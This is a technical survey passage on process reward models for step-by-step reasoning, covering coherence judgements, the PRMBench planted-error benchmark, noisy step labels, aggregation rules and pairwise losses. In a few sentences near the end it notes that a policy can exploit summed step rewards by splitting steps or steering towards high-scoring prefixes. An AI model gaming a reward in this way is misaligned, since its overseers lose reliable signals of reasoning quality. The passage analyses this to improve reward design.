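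Lee and Hockenmaier accept that coherence is more subjective than their other criteria. Writers leave out what they expect readers to fill in, and readers differ in what they can fill in. For example, one collection of explanations for science questions includes the sentence "A part of something is present in that something". Annotators for one later dataset marked it as necessary to the argument, while annotators for another marked it as unnecessary.

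Readers can disagree in the same way about "Pip is a wren, so Pip has feathers", which leaves out the line "Pip is a bird". As with atomicity, whether the step is coherent depends on which inferences the reader accepts.

But the disagreement is about omissions. It gives no reason to doubt that an unexplained 42 is a fault, or that a trace is incoherent if it uses a result before deriving it. A developer can also specify the audience, for instance by telling annotators to accept anything a secondary-school student would know. Lee and Hockenmaier suggest collecting many judgements about which steps a writer may leave out. With enough judgements, a label could record how many readers needed the missing line, rather than one annotator's opinion.

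Judging coherence is still less objective than checking a sum, but these replies suggest that the objection applies mainly to small gaps in an argument, where a reward model's training labels would be noisiest.

### Whether judges can tell the criteria apart

Even a clear definition helps little if the judge gives every criterion the same score. The study by Pathak and colleagues, which mainly compares models, raises this worry. They sampled 16 traces per problem from nine open models on six benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then rated a selection of the traces from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. Faithfulness here means internal consistency, not whether the written steps reflect what produced the answer. The study's Filtered Reasoning Score is the average rating of the 10% of traces in which a model was most confident, as measured by the probabilities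 of its least likely tokens.

The Filtered Reasoning Score can distinguish between models with the same accuracy. Two models each solved 63.6% of the problems in a set of competition mathematics, but their scores differed by 16.5 points out of 100. Three of the four criteria behind the score, coherence, utility and faithfulness, ranked the 54 combinations of model and benchmark similarly, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Factuality correlated less with the other three, at 0.35 to 0.61. Ranking the models by coherence alone still gave almost the same order as using all four criteria.

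The correlations may come from the traces themselves, because a model that loses track of its argument is likely to contradict itself and waste steps as well. The description also suggests that the correlations compare averages for each model and benchmark. If so, they would be high even if the three qualities often differed within individual traces, because a weak model would have low averages on all three.

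The other explanation is a halo effect, in which a judge's overall impression influences every rating. This was likely because GPT-4o-mini gave all four ratings in a single response and could see the correct answer, so knowing that a trace had failed could lower every rating. The instructions also overlap, since the judge must deduct faithfulness points for unjustified leaps and coherence points for missing connecting logic, which are nearly the same fault.

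If the halo effect were complete, the factuality ratings would always have moved with the others, but they sometimes didn't. In some confident traces, Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model, solved the problem and then kept repeating itself. The judge rated one of these traces 5 for factuality and 2 for each of the other three criteria. But Pathak and colleagues also say that factual errors were rare on these mostly arithmetic benchmarks. If most factuality ratings were high, they varied little, and that alone would weaken their correlations with the other ratings.

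To check the judge against human ratings, the study had ten people rate 500 traces, and 78% of the judge's ratings were within one point of theirs. This figure pools all four criteria, so it can't show whether the judge separates coherence from utility. Each trace also had only one human rater, whose overall impression could have influenced all four marks. The overlapping instructions alone could account for much of the correlation, and we can't tell from the study how much the judge's overall impression added.

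The ratings also differ from a PRM's scores. Pathak and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15 between the two across all traces, which rose to 0.78 when they kept only the confident traces. A PRM and a judge with a rubric may therefore measure different things, even when both are meant to assess the reasoning.

Do and colleagues tried to improve such judgements by showing the judge only the problem, the earlier steps and the step to be rated. Hiding the later steps matters especially for coherence. If the policy writes "Pip is a bird, so Pip has feathers" and derives "Pip is a bird" one line later, a judge who sees both lines can easily miss that the premise was used before it was derived.

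Seven models judged the coherence of steps in grade-school and competition problems, both with the whole trace visible and with the later steps hidden. Hiding the later steps improved agreement with the experts' coherence labels in 11 of the 14 comparisons, measured by a score that gives equal weight to coherent and incoherent steps. The gains were mostly small for larger models. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.759 to 0.772 on grade-school problems and from 0.695 to 0.696 on competition problems. Hiding the later steps often helped much more when the models judged whether a step was correct.

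The equal weighting matters because most steps were coherent. When shown the whole trace, the small model Phi-3.5-mini agreed with the experts on 83.9% of the grade-school steps, but its balanced score was only 0.498. A judge that called every step coherent could have done about as well on both measures.

### Errors planted in correct solutions

A cleaner way to test a judge is to introduce one known flaw into a good trace and check whether the judge detects it. In *FACT-E*, Sun, Zuo and colleagues use controlled changes like this to separate real dependence between steps from the judge's own bias. They warn that a model may confidently call a trace coherent even when one step doesn't imply the next.

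*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this kind for PRMs. Its authors had GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K to contain a specified type of error. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 labelled steps. A typical solution has about 13 steps, two of them faulty. Volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and found that over 92% of the changes were correct and reasonable, so some of the labels are probably wrong.

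The nine categories fall into three groups. *Simplicity* covers redundant steps and circular logic. *Soundness* covers false statements, contradictions between steps, rules borrowed from a domain where they don't apply, and errors stated with great confidence. *Sensitivity* covers missing prerequisites, subtly altered statements, and a control category in which the solutions differ but are all correct.

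Song and colleagues rate each scorer by combining how well it identifies correct steps with how well it identifies faulty ones. Random guessing gets 50. The table shows the categories closest to coherence, with false statements for comparison. GPT-4o and Gemini are general models prompted to act as critics.

| Planted error | People | Average of 14 open PRMs | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Thinking |
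|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | 80.2 | 50.5 | 50.4 | 57.0 | 68.5 |
| Circular logic | 81.7 | 52.9 | 58.8 | 62.4 | 63.8 |
| Missing prerequisite | 81.6 | 54.4 | 60.3 | 62.5 | 60.3 |
| Contradiction between steps | 85.0 | 58.1 | 71.1 | 69.7 | 71.3 |
| False statement | 84.8 | 61.5 | 73.7 | 72.0 | 72.9 |
| All nine categories | 83.8 | 57.7 | 68.2 | 66.8 | 68.8 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best of the open PRMs, was clearly better than chance at finding false statements and contradictions. It was no better than chance at finding redundant steps, and only moderately good at finding circular logic and missing prerequisites. In those three categories, every sentence can be true, and the fault lies in how a step relates to the rest of the trace. A contradiction is also a relation between steps, but planting one in a correct solution usually makes at least one sentence false, and the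 PRM can catch that sentence without comparing it with other steps. The pattern is consistent with a scorer that is better at checking individual statements than at tracking how steps depend on each other.

The result for redundancy needs careful interpretation because a redundant step is correct. A PRM trained to recognise correct steps should therefore give it a high score, which the benchmark counts as a miss. Song and colleagues treat circular logic as a form of redundancy because the reasoning loops back to an earlier step, but it can also be a failure of coherence. If a trace supports A with B and B with A, whichever claim came first relied on one that the trace had not yet established.

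People scored 81.6 on missing prerequisites and 84.8 on false statements. The difference should have been much larger if missing prerequisites were mostly a matter of taste, as the objection about subjectivity holds. This suggests that people largely agree about serious gaps. It is weaker evidence about trivial ones, because GPT-4o was told to create errors, not acceptable shortcuts.

Many of the PRMs also approved too many steps. ReasonEval-7B was right about 95.5% of the correct steps but only 21.2% of the faulty ones. For RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B, the figures were 95.0% and 13.0%. This explains why the open PRMs averaged 95.3 in the control category, where the solutions contain no errors and a scorer that approves every step does well.

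Lee and Hockenmaier compared models' scores on contradictions, which they take as a test of validity, with their scores on missing prerequisites, which they take as a test of coherence. Models that did well on one tended to do well on the other, so they conclude that the two abilities probably transfer. One clear exception is Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which scored 71.6 on contradictions and 47.4 on missing prerequisites when Song and colleagues prompted it to act as a critic.

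Finding planted errors is also a different skill from choosing good answers. Song and colleagues had seven PRMs each choose among eight solutions per problem. Math-Shepherd had the lowest benchmark score of the seven (47.0) but chose correctly 74.3% of the time, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had the highest (65.5) and chose correctly 73.4% of the time. All seven were within about two and a half points of each other at choosing, so their ranking on this task means little, but the comparison shows that a PRM can choose answers well while missing most kinds of broken logic.

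The models in the table date from early 2025 or before, so the scores don't show how well current models perform. Researchers still use the benchmark. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) reports results for its individual categories, along with separate accuracies for correct steps, faulty steps and finding the first error, which make it easy to spot a PRM that approves nearly everything. Papers can describe the categories differently, however. Song and colleagues define a contradiction as a conflict between any two steps, however far apart, while *R-PRM* (2025) describes the same category as checking that steps flow logically from one to the next, which is closer to coherence between neighbouring steps.

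### Coherence computed from scores alone

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) uses "coherence" in another sense. Its method measures how much an existing PRM's scores vary between neighbouring steps, without comparing the steps' content.

The method cuts the list of scores into consecutive groups of three, called windows. If *μ* is the average score in a window and *σ* the standard deviation (a measure of how far the scores spread around the average), the window's score is

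*R* = 0.6 · *μ* · exp(−2*σ*/*μ*) + 0.4 · *μ*,

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The trace's score is the average over its windows. When the three scores are equal, *σ* is zero and *R* is just their average. The more they vary, the further *R* falls below it.

This detects sudden changes in the PRM's scores. Three steps that score 0.9 each give a window score of 0.9. If the middle one drops to 0.3, the average falls to 0.7 but the window score falls to about 0.47. When the PRM is reliable, such a drop may well mark a step that doesn't fit, so the penalty can partly reflect coherence in the ordinary sense.

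But the formula can favour consistently doubtful steps over mostly good ones. Three steps that score 0.5 each get a window score of 0.5, slightly more than the two good steps and one bad one. The formula also ignores the order of scores within a window, so it penalises a recovery from a mistake as heavily as the mistake itself. And because the windows don't overlap, it can miss a sharp drop in scores from one window to the next. If three steps score 0.9 and the next three score 0.3, neither window has any spread, so the trace gets no penalty for the drop.

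The method also can't detect flaws that the PRM's scores don't reflect. For example, if the PRM gives 0.9 to "Pip is a bird, so Pip has feathers" when it comes first, and 0.9 to the steps around it, the scores in the window don't vary.

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues report a similar case. The problem asks for the largest possible value of (*wx* + *xy* + *yz*)/(*w*² + *x*² + *y*² + *z*²) for positive numbers. The model assumed that all four numbers were equal and answered 3/4, but the true maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The solution was well organised and its step scores varied little, so its overall process score was high, at 0.736, compared with an average of 0.643 for incorrect solutions to the same problem. On Lee and Hockenmaier's definition, a step that relies on an unestablished assumption is incoherent, but the PRM hadn't penalised this one, so the scores around it stayed steady.

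## What a step's score estimates and how scores are combined

A PRM's score of 0.9 for a step can estimate any one of four quantities, depending on how developers labelled the training data. Papers call all four a process reward, but the four can have completely different values for the same step.

### Four targets

Let *c*ₜ be 1 if step *t* is correct and 0 if it isn't. Each probability below is conditional on the problem and the first *t* steps.

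| Target | Formula |
|---|---|
| This step is correct | P(*c*ₜ = 1) |
| No error has occurred so far | P(*c*₁ = *c*₂ = … = *c*ₜ = 1) |
| The answer will probably be right from here | *Q*ₜ = P(final answer is correct) |
| This step raised that probability | *A*ₜ = *Q*ₜ − *Q*ₜ₋₁ |

*Q*₀ is the chance of success from the problem alone. *Q* and *A* also depend on which policy finishes the solution.

Suppose a policy solves 3*x* + 5 = 20 in 90% of attempts (an invented figure). In one attempt, it makes a subtraction error and later detects it.

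| Step | Correct | No error so far | *Q* | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We need the *x* for which 3*x* + 5 = 20." | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| "Subtract 5 from both sides: 3*x* = 25." | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| "Divide both sides by 3: *x* = 25/3." | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| "Check: 3 × 25/3 + 5 = 30, not 20." | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | +0.5 |

The check on the last line is a correct step in a trace that already contains an error. It makes success likely again, and most of that likelihood comes from the check itself.

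*BioPRM* (2026), which scores the steps of laboratory protocols, uses the first target because an error early in a protocol doesn't automatically make the later steps wrong. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) choose the second in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*. They argue that later steps inherit an error, so whether each one is correct by itself no longer has a clear answer. Their argument fits the division by 3 better than the check. Under the strict reading of coherence, the division is incoherent because it relies on 3*x* = 25, while the check is fine because it only tests a proposed answer, yet both steps fail under the second target.

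The third target mixes the quality of a step with the quality of what came before it. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) describe a search that can keep only two prefixes. It keeps one whose latest step lowered the chance of success by 0.05, because the prefix was already promising, and drops one whose latest step raised the chance by 0.20 from a weaker start. They therefore reward the change in the chance of success, *A*, which they call progress. But progress is near zero at every step if the policy finishing the solution can succeed from any prefix, or from none, so they measure it with a separate policy, chosen so that progress differs between steps.

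Researchers disagree about what a process reward is for. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, hold that a step's correctness shouldn't depend on which policy finishes the solution. Setlur and colleagues want the reward to lead to right answers, and point out that a policy may need trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps to find one. That is a good argument if only the answer matters, but only the first two targets address whether the reasoning holds.

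*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) defines a step as correct if at least one correct solution contains it, which would join the two sides. The definition assumes that a single incorrect step always leads to a wrong answer. The face-mask solution is a counterexample because it reached the correct answer, 12, through "there are 2 days in a day", and the definition would count that faulty step as correct.

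### From labels to scores

Developers usually train a PRM as a classifier. Each training step has a label *y*ₜ, the PRM outputs a score *r*ₜ between 0 and 1, and training reduces the cross-entropy loss

*L* = −Σ [*y*ₜ log *r*ₜ + (1 − *y*ₜ) log(1 − *r*ₜ)].

For a step labelled 1, the loss is 0.11 if the score is 0.9 and 0.92 if the score is 0.4. If 70% of the steps in a group that the PRM cannot distinguish are labelled 1, a score of 0.7 minimizes the average loss on them. The PRM therefore learns to predict the labels, whatever property they record. The loss is called pointwise because it compares each score with that step's label, whereas pairwise losses compare two scores with each other.

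### Labels from people

For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues had labellers mark each step as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and contains only computations that are easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution. All other steps are negative. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, and in the phase that produced most of the data they stopped at the first negative step.

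Because labelling stopped at the first error, the labels can't distinguish the first two targets, "this step is correct" and "no error so far". The two always agree up to and including that error. How the PRM scores the check in the algebra example therefore depends on how it generalises.

Of the criteria for these labels, the requirement that computations be easy to verify comes closest to a rule about atomicity. A labeller who followed it would pass "Pip is a wren, so Pip has feathers", since the missing line is obvious, and reject a line that compressed a page of algebra, even if the result was right. A labeller who notices the gap in an incoherent step should reject the step as inappropriate in context, whatever the final answer. But the dataset contains few incoherent steps from solutions with right answers, because Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labellers wrong-answer solutions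 that their current PRM had rated highly. They chose these because each was sure to contain a mistake the PRM had missed.

### Labels from sampled completions

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. They estimated this potential by having a language model finish the solution several times from that step and counting how many completions reached that answer.

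Suppose the model writes 8 completions from each of three successive prefixes, and 6, 2 and 0 of them reach the right answer. The *soft* labels are the fractions 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The *hard* label is 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 otherwise, so the hard labels are 1, 1 and 0. Progress is the change in the estimated chance of success after each step, which is −0.5 for the second step and −0.25 for the third.

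A soft label estimates *Q* directly. Developers use the hard label as a stand-in for correctness, but it can mark a wrong step as correct or a correct step as wrong. If the model recovers from a wrong step in 20% of its completions, the probability that at least one of the eight succeeds, giving the step the label 1, is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 0.83. If a correct step on a hard problem leads to the right answer only 10% of the time, the probability that all eight fail, giving the step the label 0, is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. Generating more completions makes correct steps less likely to be labeled 0 but wrong steps more likely to be labeled 1.

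This procedure doesn't check whether a step follows from what came before it. "Pip is a bird, so Pip has feathers" gets the label 1 even when the trace hasn't established that Pip is a bird, because the completions still end in "yes". The fused step "Pip is a wren, so Pip has feathers" also gets the label 1. On a yes-or-no question, at least one of eight random guesses would be right 99.6% of the time, so almost any step would get the label 1.

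### Labels from judges and proof checkers

A language model that judges a step by reading it can reject the step even if the answer comes out right. Whether it rejects incoherent or fused steps depends on its instructions and its ability. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for question answering with retrieved documents. Its research team agreed with the judge on 84% of the steps in 50 traces. In a second comparison, between the judge and a frontier model, agreement varied widely by type of step. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning. Agreement was therefore close to chance on the reasoning steps, where coherence is at issue. However, these steps made up only a tenth of the comparison, and the judge had to decide whether each one provided "new useful information",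 which is a vague criterion.

*LeanPRM* (2026) uses a proof checker to define a correct step precisely. It pairs each step with a line in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and counts the step as correct if Lean accepts the line. The label therefore marks the first unjustified step. ProcessBench, a benchmark of 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the earliest error, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. A true step that skips its justification can therefore be an error in *LeanPRM* but not in ProcessBench. *LeanPRM* suggests that this difference may explain most of its verifier's weaker results on ProcessBench. It doesn't test this directly, but the number of flags the verifier placed before the experts' first error rose from 158 to 379 over three checkpoints.

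Lean can also reject correct mathematics. One solution used the fact that *x* − *y* divides *x*ᵐ − *y*ᵐ, but the Lean line named the corresponding lemma in a form that the installed library didn't accept, so the step went into the data as a misapplied theorem.

### How noisy the sampled labels are

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, contains the best-known comparison of label sources. The team trained PRMs on labels from people, a language-model judge and sampled completions. On ProcessBench, a PRM must find the step with the first error or recognise that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions. The last column shows how often each PRM picked a correct answer from eight solutions.

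| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Completions (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best error detection with the least data. The Qwen team's sampled labels were best for choosing answers, but the scores in that column span only 1.6 points. A majority vote over the eight answers beat every PRM, with 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach a right answer through flawed steps. Best-of-N counts these solutions as successes, so a PRM that correctly marks them down can score lower.

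The noise in sampled labels did the most harm on hard problems. On grade-school problems, the PRM trained on labels from the Qwen team's completions had a higher F1 than the one trained on human labels (74.0 against 68.2). On the olympiad-level Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on human labels did better (44.3 against 19.8), although all its labels came from the easier MATH dataset.

ProcessBench also contains 521 solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. Averaged over four problem sets, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the error in 3.8% of them, and the PRM trained on human labels found it in 38.2%. One would expect this gap, because Math-Shepherd labels a step correct if the right answer is still reachable from it.

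The Qwen team dealt with this by keeping a solution only if the judge and the completions agreed on where its first error was. About 40% of the 860,000 samples remained, and a PRM trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. The 7B PRM that the team released, which was trained on a larger filtered set, reached an F1 of 73.5 and found 53.9% of the errors in solutions with right answers. Hard and soft labels based on the completion counts had performed alike on unfiltered data, but hard labels were clearly better after filtering. The team suggests that soft labels give many correct steps a score below 1, which makes right and wrong steps harder to tell apart.

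Xie and colleagues measured the label noise by comparing hard labels with human marks on the PRM800K test set. Between 61% and 67% of the labels were correct, depending on which model wrote the completions. Labels from larger general models were no more accurate than those from a 1.5B mathematics model. A stronger model fails less often after a correct step, but it also reaches the right answer more often after a wrong one, which can cause the wrong step to be labelled correct.

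Their first correction targets these repairs. A language model checks whether each successful completion explicitly revises the step being labelled. If it does, the completion counts as a failure for that step. For example, if 3 of 8 completions succeed but all three revise the step, its hard label changes from 1 to 0. Their second correction, made during training, replaces a label with the PRM's own score wherever the two differ by more than a set threshold, and the PRM then trains again.

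On ProcessBench, the PRM's F1 rose from 30.4 with raw labels to a reported 44.3 with the first correction and 57.4 with both. Its accuracy when choosing among eight solutions rose from 71.5% to 75.9%, about the same as a majority vote (75.8%). The second correction is harder to justify than the first. Xie and colleagues argue that little noise remains by then, so a strong disagreement between the PRM and a label probably means the label is wrong. But in their own comparison with human marks, only 67% to 71% of the corrected labels were accurate. The method helped on this benchmark, but it could also entrench mistakes that the PRM makes confidently.

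Sampled labels can be less noisy in other settings. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains models to write software tests, labels a step by comparing its success rate with that of the preceding prefix. The researchers inspected 450 of these labels and corrected 46, or about 10%. However, they reviewed existing labels instead of labelling from scratch, and reviewing tends to raise agreement.

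### Learning step scores from final answers alone

Jia and colleagues do without step labels altogether. Their PRM outputs *p*ₜ, the probability that the prefix ending at step *t* contains an error, and the only training signal is whether the trace's final answer was wrong. They start from the idea that a chain of reasoning is as strong as its weakest link, so a trace is wrong if and only if at least one prefix is. A formula combines the error probabilities into one prediction for the trace:

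*p*(trace) = Σ *w*ₜ *p*ₜ, where *w*ₜ = exp(*p*ₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(*p*ⱼ/α).

Prefixes with a higher error probability get more weight. For the values 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the plain average is 0.48 and the maximum is 0.9. The formula gives 0.61 when α is 1 and 0.85 when α is 0.2. Training applies the cross-entropy loss to this combined value.

This can locate an error even though no label marks its position, because the model learns from many traces. Sound opening steps also occur in traces with right answers, and training on those traces pushes the steps' error probabilities towards 0. The model therefore learns to assign high error probabilities to the kinds of step that occur mainly in traces with wrong answers. Taking the maximum would express the weakest-link idea more directly, but when Jia and colleagues tried it, the PRM became an outcome reward model, making meaningful predictions only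 at the last step, which is enough to judge the answer.

With a Qwen 7B base model, the method reached an F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench. The next best method that needed no human step labels got 38.1, and *SCAN* (2025), which uses a confidence measure to clean up sampled labels, got 29.1. Jia and colleagues had chosen α on one of the benchmark's four parts, and on the other three the method leads the next best by only about 1 point. It takes little compute because it needs no completions, but its F1 is well below the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues obtained with human labels.

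When a trace reaches the right answer, training lowers the error probability of every step in it, including incoherent or fused ones. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that right answers from flawed reasoning break their assumption. In one experiment, they reduced the human step labels in PRM800K to a single label per trace that recorded whether any step was wrong. A model trained on these labels nearly matched a PRM trained on the full step labels. Not knowing where the error is may therefore do less harm than treating a right answer as proof of sound steps.

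### PRMs that write an analysis first

The PRMs above output a number directly, whereas *R-PRM* first writes an analysis of the step and then a verdict of "yes" or "no". The analysis reviews the earlier steps, identifies the current step's purpose and the source of its data, checks that it coheres with the steps before it, and verifies the calculation. In the trace that begins "Pip is a bird, so Pip has feathers", checking where the data come from should expose the missing premise.

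To train it, the researchers had Llama-3.3-70B write four analyses for each labelled step from PRM800K and kept those whose verdict matched the human label. They fine-tuned a 7B Qwen mathematics model on the resulting examples, which numbered about 289,000. In a second stage, they trained the model to prefer analyses with correct verdicts over those with incorrect ones. When scoring a step, the model writes ten analyses, and the score is the average probability of "yes" across them.

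R-PRM reached an F1 of 65.2 on ProcessBench after the first stage and 70.4 after the second. The paper claims a gain of 11.9 points over a PRM that scores directly and was trained on the same human labels. It lists that PRM's average as 58.5, but the four results in the same row average 56.5, which matches the figure in Zhang and colleagues' table. The gain is therefore about 13.9 points. The Qwen team's released 7B PRM, which was trained on far more data, scored higher, at 73.5.

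On PRMBench, the benchmark of planted errors, R-PRM scored 66.8 overall, compared with 58.3 for the direct PRM. It scored 58.2 against 47.8 on circular logic, and 61.2 against 52.9 on missing prerequisites. But it also led by a similar margin on plain false statements, 72.1 against 62.1, so the benefit may come from reasoning about the step at all, rather than from the coherence check in particular. The second stage of training lowered R-PRM's score on circular logic from 64.7 to 58.2. This stage rewarded only correct verdicts, and an analysis can reach one without covering how the steps depend on each other.

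R-PRM also guided a policy by choosing among eight candidates at each step. The policy averaged 49.4% across six sets of problems, compared with 46.8% when guided by the Qwen team's PRM and 48.0% for a majority vote over eight full solutions. The lead over voting comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. Without that set, the vote averages 46.2% and R-PRM 45.2%.

### Combining the scores of a trace

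The table compares five aggregation rules, which are formulas that combine step scores into one number. One column shows the results for a trace whose steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9. The other columns show the results for a single step that scores 0.9, before and after the policy splits it into three smaller steps that each score 0.9.

| Rule | 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.9 | One step | Split into three |
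|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.26 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sum | 3.0 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

The same four scores can look excellent under one rule and poor under another. The right rule depends on what each score estimates. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are, then the product of the scores is the probability that the whole trace is correct. Lightman and colleagues and *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) use the product for this reason. If each score is instead the probability that no error has occurred so far, then the last score alone is the probability that the whole trace is correct.

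The last score is also the natural choice when scores estimate *Q*. Suppose the estimated chance of success runs 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. The solution has almost certainly reached the right answer, but the product is 0.23 because it counts the early uncertainty twice, even though later steps resolved it. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this in best-of-N tests, where the last score worked best for PRMs trained on sampled completions, while the product and the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on labels from people or a judge. Progress is the only target that suits a sum, because adding up *A*₁ = *Q*₁ − *Q*₀, *A*₂ = *Q*₂ − *Q*₁ and so on leaves only the final *Q* minus *Q*₀.

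Lightman and colleagues' PRM performed about equally well whether step scores were combined by product or by minimum, picking a correct solution for 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. However, in four open PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined, the lowest score fell on the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. In those solutions, the minimum mostly reflects a judgement of the answer, even though the PRM scores every step.

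Splitting a step matters more. The three smaller steps contain the same reasoning as the original, yet the sum triples and the product falls by a fifth. Lightman and colleagues note that the product is slightly biased against solutions with more steps. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that sums have the opposite problem in reinforcement learning, because the possible total grows with the number of steps and a policy can exploit this during training. The minimum stays within the range of a single score.

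Dividing by the number of steps only partly solves this. *ScalePRM* (2025) gives each correct step +1/*K* and each incorrect step −1/*K* in a solution of *K* steps, so a fully correct solution totals 1 regardless of its length. But an average still rewards splitting when the trace contains a weak step. If the policy splits the first step of the trace in the table into three steps that score 0.9, the mean rises from 0.75 to 0.80, because the 0.4 now counts for one sixth of the total instead of one quarter. Splitting a step doesn't change the progress sum, because the added terms cancel.

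The arithmetic assumes that each smaller step scores the same as the original, but a real PRM may score them differently. Suppose a fused step contains three inferences, each with a 0.9 chance of being correct given the ones before. A well-calibrated PRM would give the fused step 0.73 and each separate step 0.9. Splitting the step would then leave the product unchanged but raise the minimum from 0.73 to 0.9. So the minimum, which looks neutral in the table, can favour finer steps, and the product penalises them only if the PRM scored the fused step too high. An aggregation rule can therefore reward or penalise atomicity even when no training label covers it.

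## Training on comparisons between alternative next steps

A pointwise label marks a step as right or wrong, but doesn't show which of two correct steps is better. "Pip is a wren, so Pip has feathers" contains no mistake, yet a labeller who wants small steps would prefer "Pip is a wren, so Pip is a bird". A comparison can record that preference without marking the longer inference as wrong. A *preference pair* consists of two candidate steps that follow the same prefix, with one marked as better. Training adjusts the reward model so that it scores the better step higher.

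### From two scores to a loss

The usual way to turn two scores into a preference is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each step a strength of e^*r*, where *r* is the step's score, and sets the probability that step *a* beats step *b* to *a*'s share of their combined strength:

P(*a* beats *b*) = e^*r*ₐ / (e^*r*ₐ + e^*r*ᵦ).

Dividing the top and bottom by e^*r*ₐ gives

P(*a* beats *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)) = σ(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ),

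where σ is the logistic function. Training makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which means minimizing the negative logarithm of that probability. If *r*₊ is the score of the better step and *r*₋ the score of the worse one, the loss for the pair is

*L* = −log σ(*r*₊ − *r*₋).

Suppose a PRM gives 1.2 to "Pip is a wren, so Pip is a bird" and 0.4 to "Pip is a wren, so Pip can sing". The gap is 0.8, so the model predicts that the first step is better with probability 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17.

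The loss also determines how strongly each pair affects training. Its gradient with respect to the gap has magnitude σ(−gap), which is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.31 in the example and 0.05 when the better step leads by 3. Most of the training signal therefore comes from pairs that the PRM ranks wrongly or can barely separate.

### Scores after different prefixes

Adding 5 to both scores in the example gives 6.2 and 5.4. The gap is still 0.8, so the probability and the loss don't change. The added constant can also differ between prefixes. A PRM could score a right and a wrong step 1.2 and 0.4 after one prefix, and 3.2 and 2.4 after another, with the same loss for both pairs. The wrong step after the second prefix would then score higher than the right step after the first.

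The constant added to every score from a given prefix doesn't affect the choice between candidates for the same next step. But an aggregation rule combines scores from different prefixes, and best-of-N compares scores from different traces. If a prefix has a low constant, a good step that follows it could receive the lowest score in the trace.

In practice, a single network produces all the scores, and developers often start from a PRM trained pointwise, so the constants are unlikely to vary freely across prefixes. But any similarity comes from the network or its earlier training, because this loss alone doesn't calibrate scores between prefixes.

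### Matched pairs in PRISM

In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) apply this loss to correct and incorrect steps. They argue that PRMs rate too many plausible but wrong steps as correct, partly because the training data is imbalanced. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, although only 14.2% of the full solutions are. A PRM trained pointwise can reduce its loss by favoring the label "correct". That bias doesn't help with matched pairs, because each pair has one correct step and one incorrect step.

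They also argue that only the score gap matters for training a policy. Reinforcement learning often maximizes the reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from a reference policy. For a single next step, the best policy under this objective satisfies

π*(*s*₊) / π*(*s*₋) = [π_ref(*s*₊) / π_ref(*s*₋)] · exp((*r*₊ − *r*₋)/β),

where *s*₊ and *s*₋ are the correct and incorrect steps. Suppose the reference policy writes the incorrect step twice as often as the correct one. With β = 0.5 and a gap of 0.8, the exponential is about 5, so the new policy writes the correct step about 2.5 times as often as the incorrect one. Adding a constant to both scores changes nothing.

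However, this derivation takes the prefix as given. A policy that writes a whole trace also determines which prefixes it reaches. If its reward is the sum of the step scores, it can increase that reward by steering towards prefixes after which every possible next step scores highly. The argument therefore supports using the loss to choose the next step, but it doesn't show that the missing calibration is harmless for complete traces.

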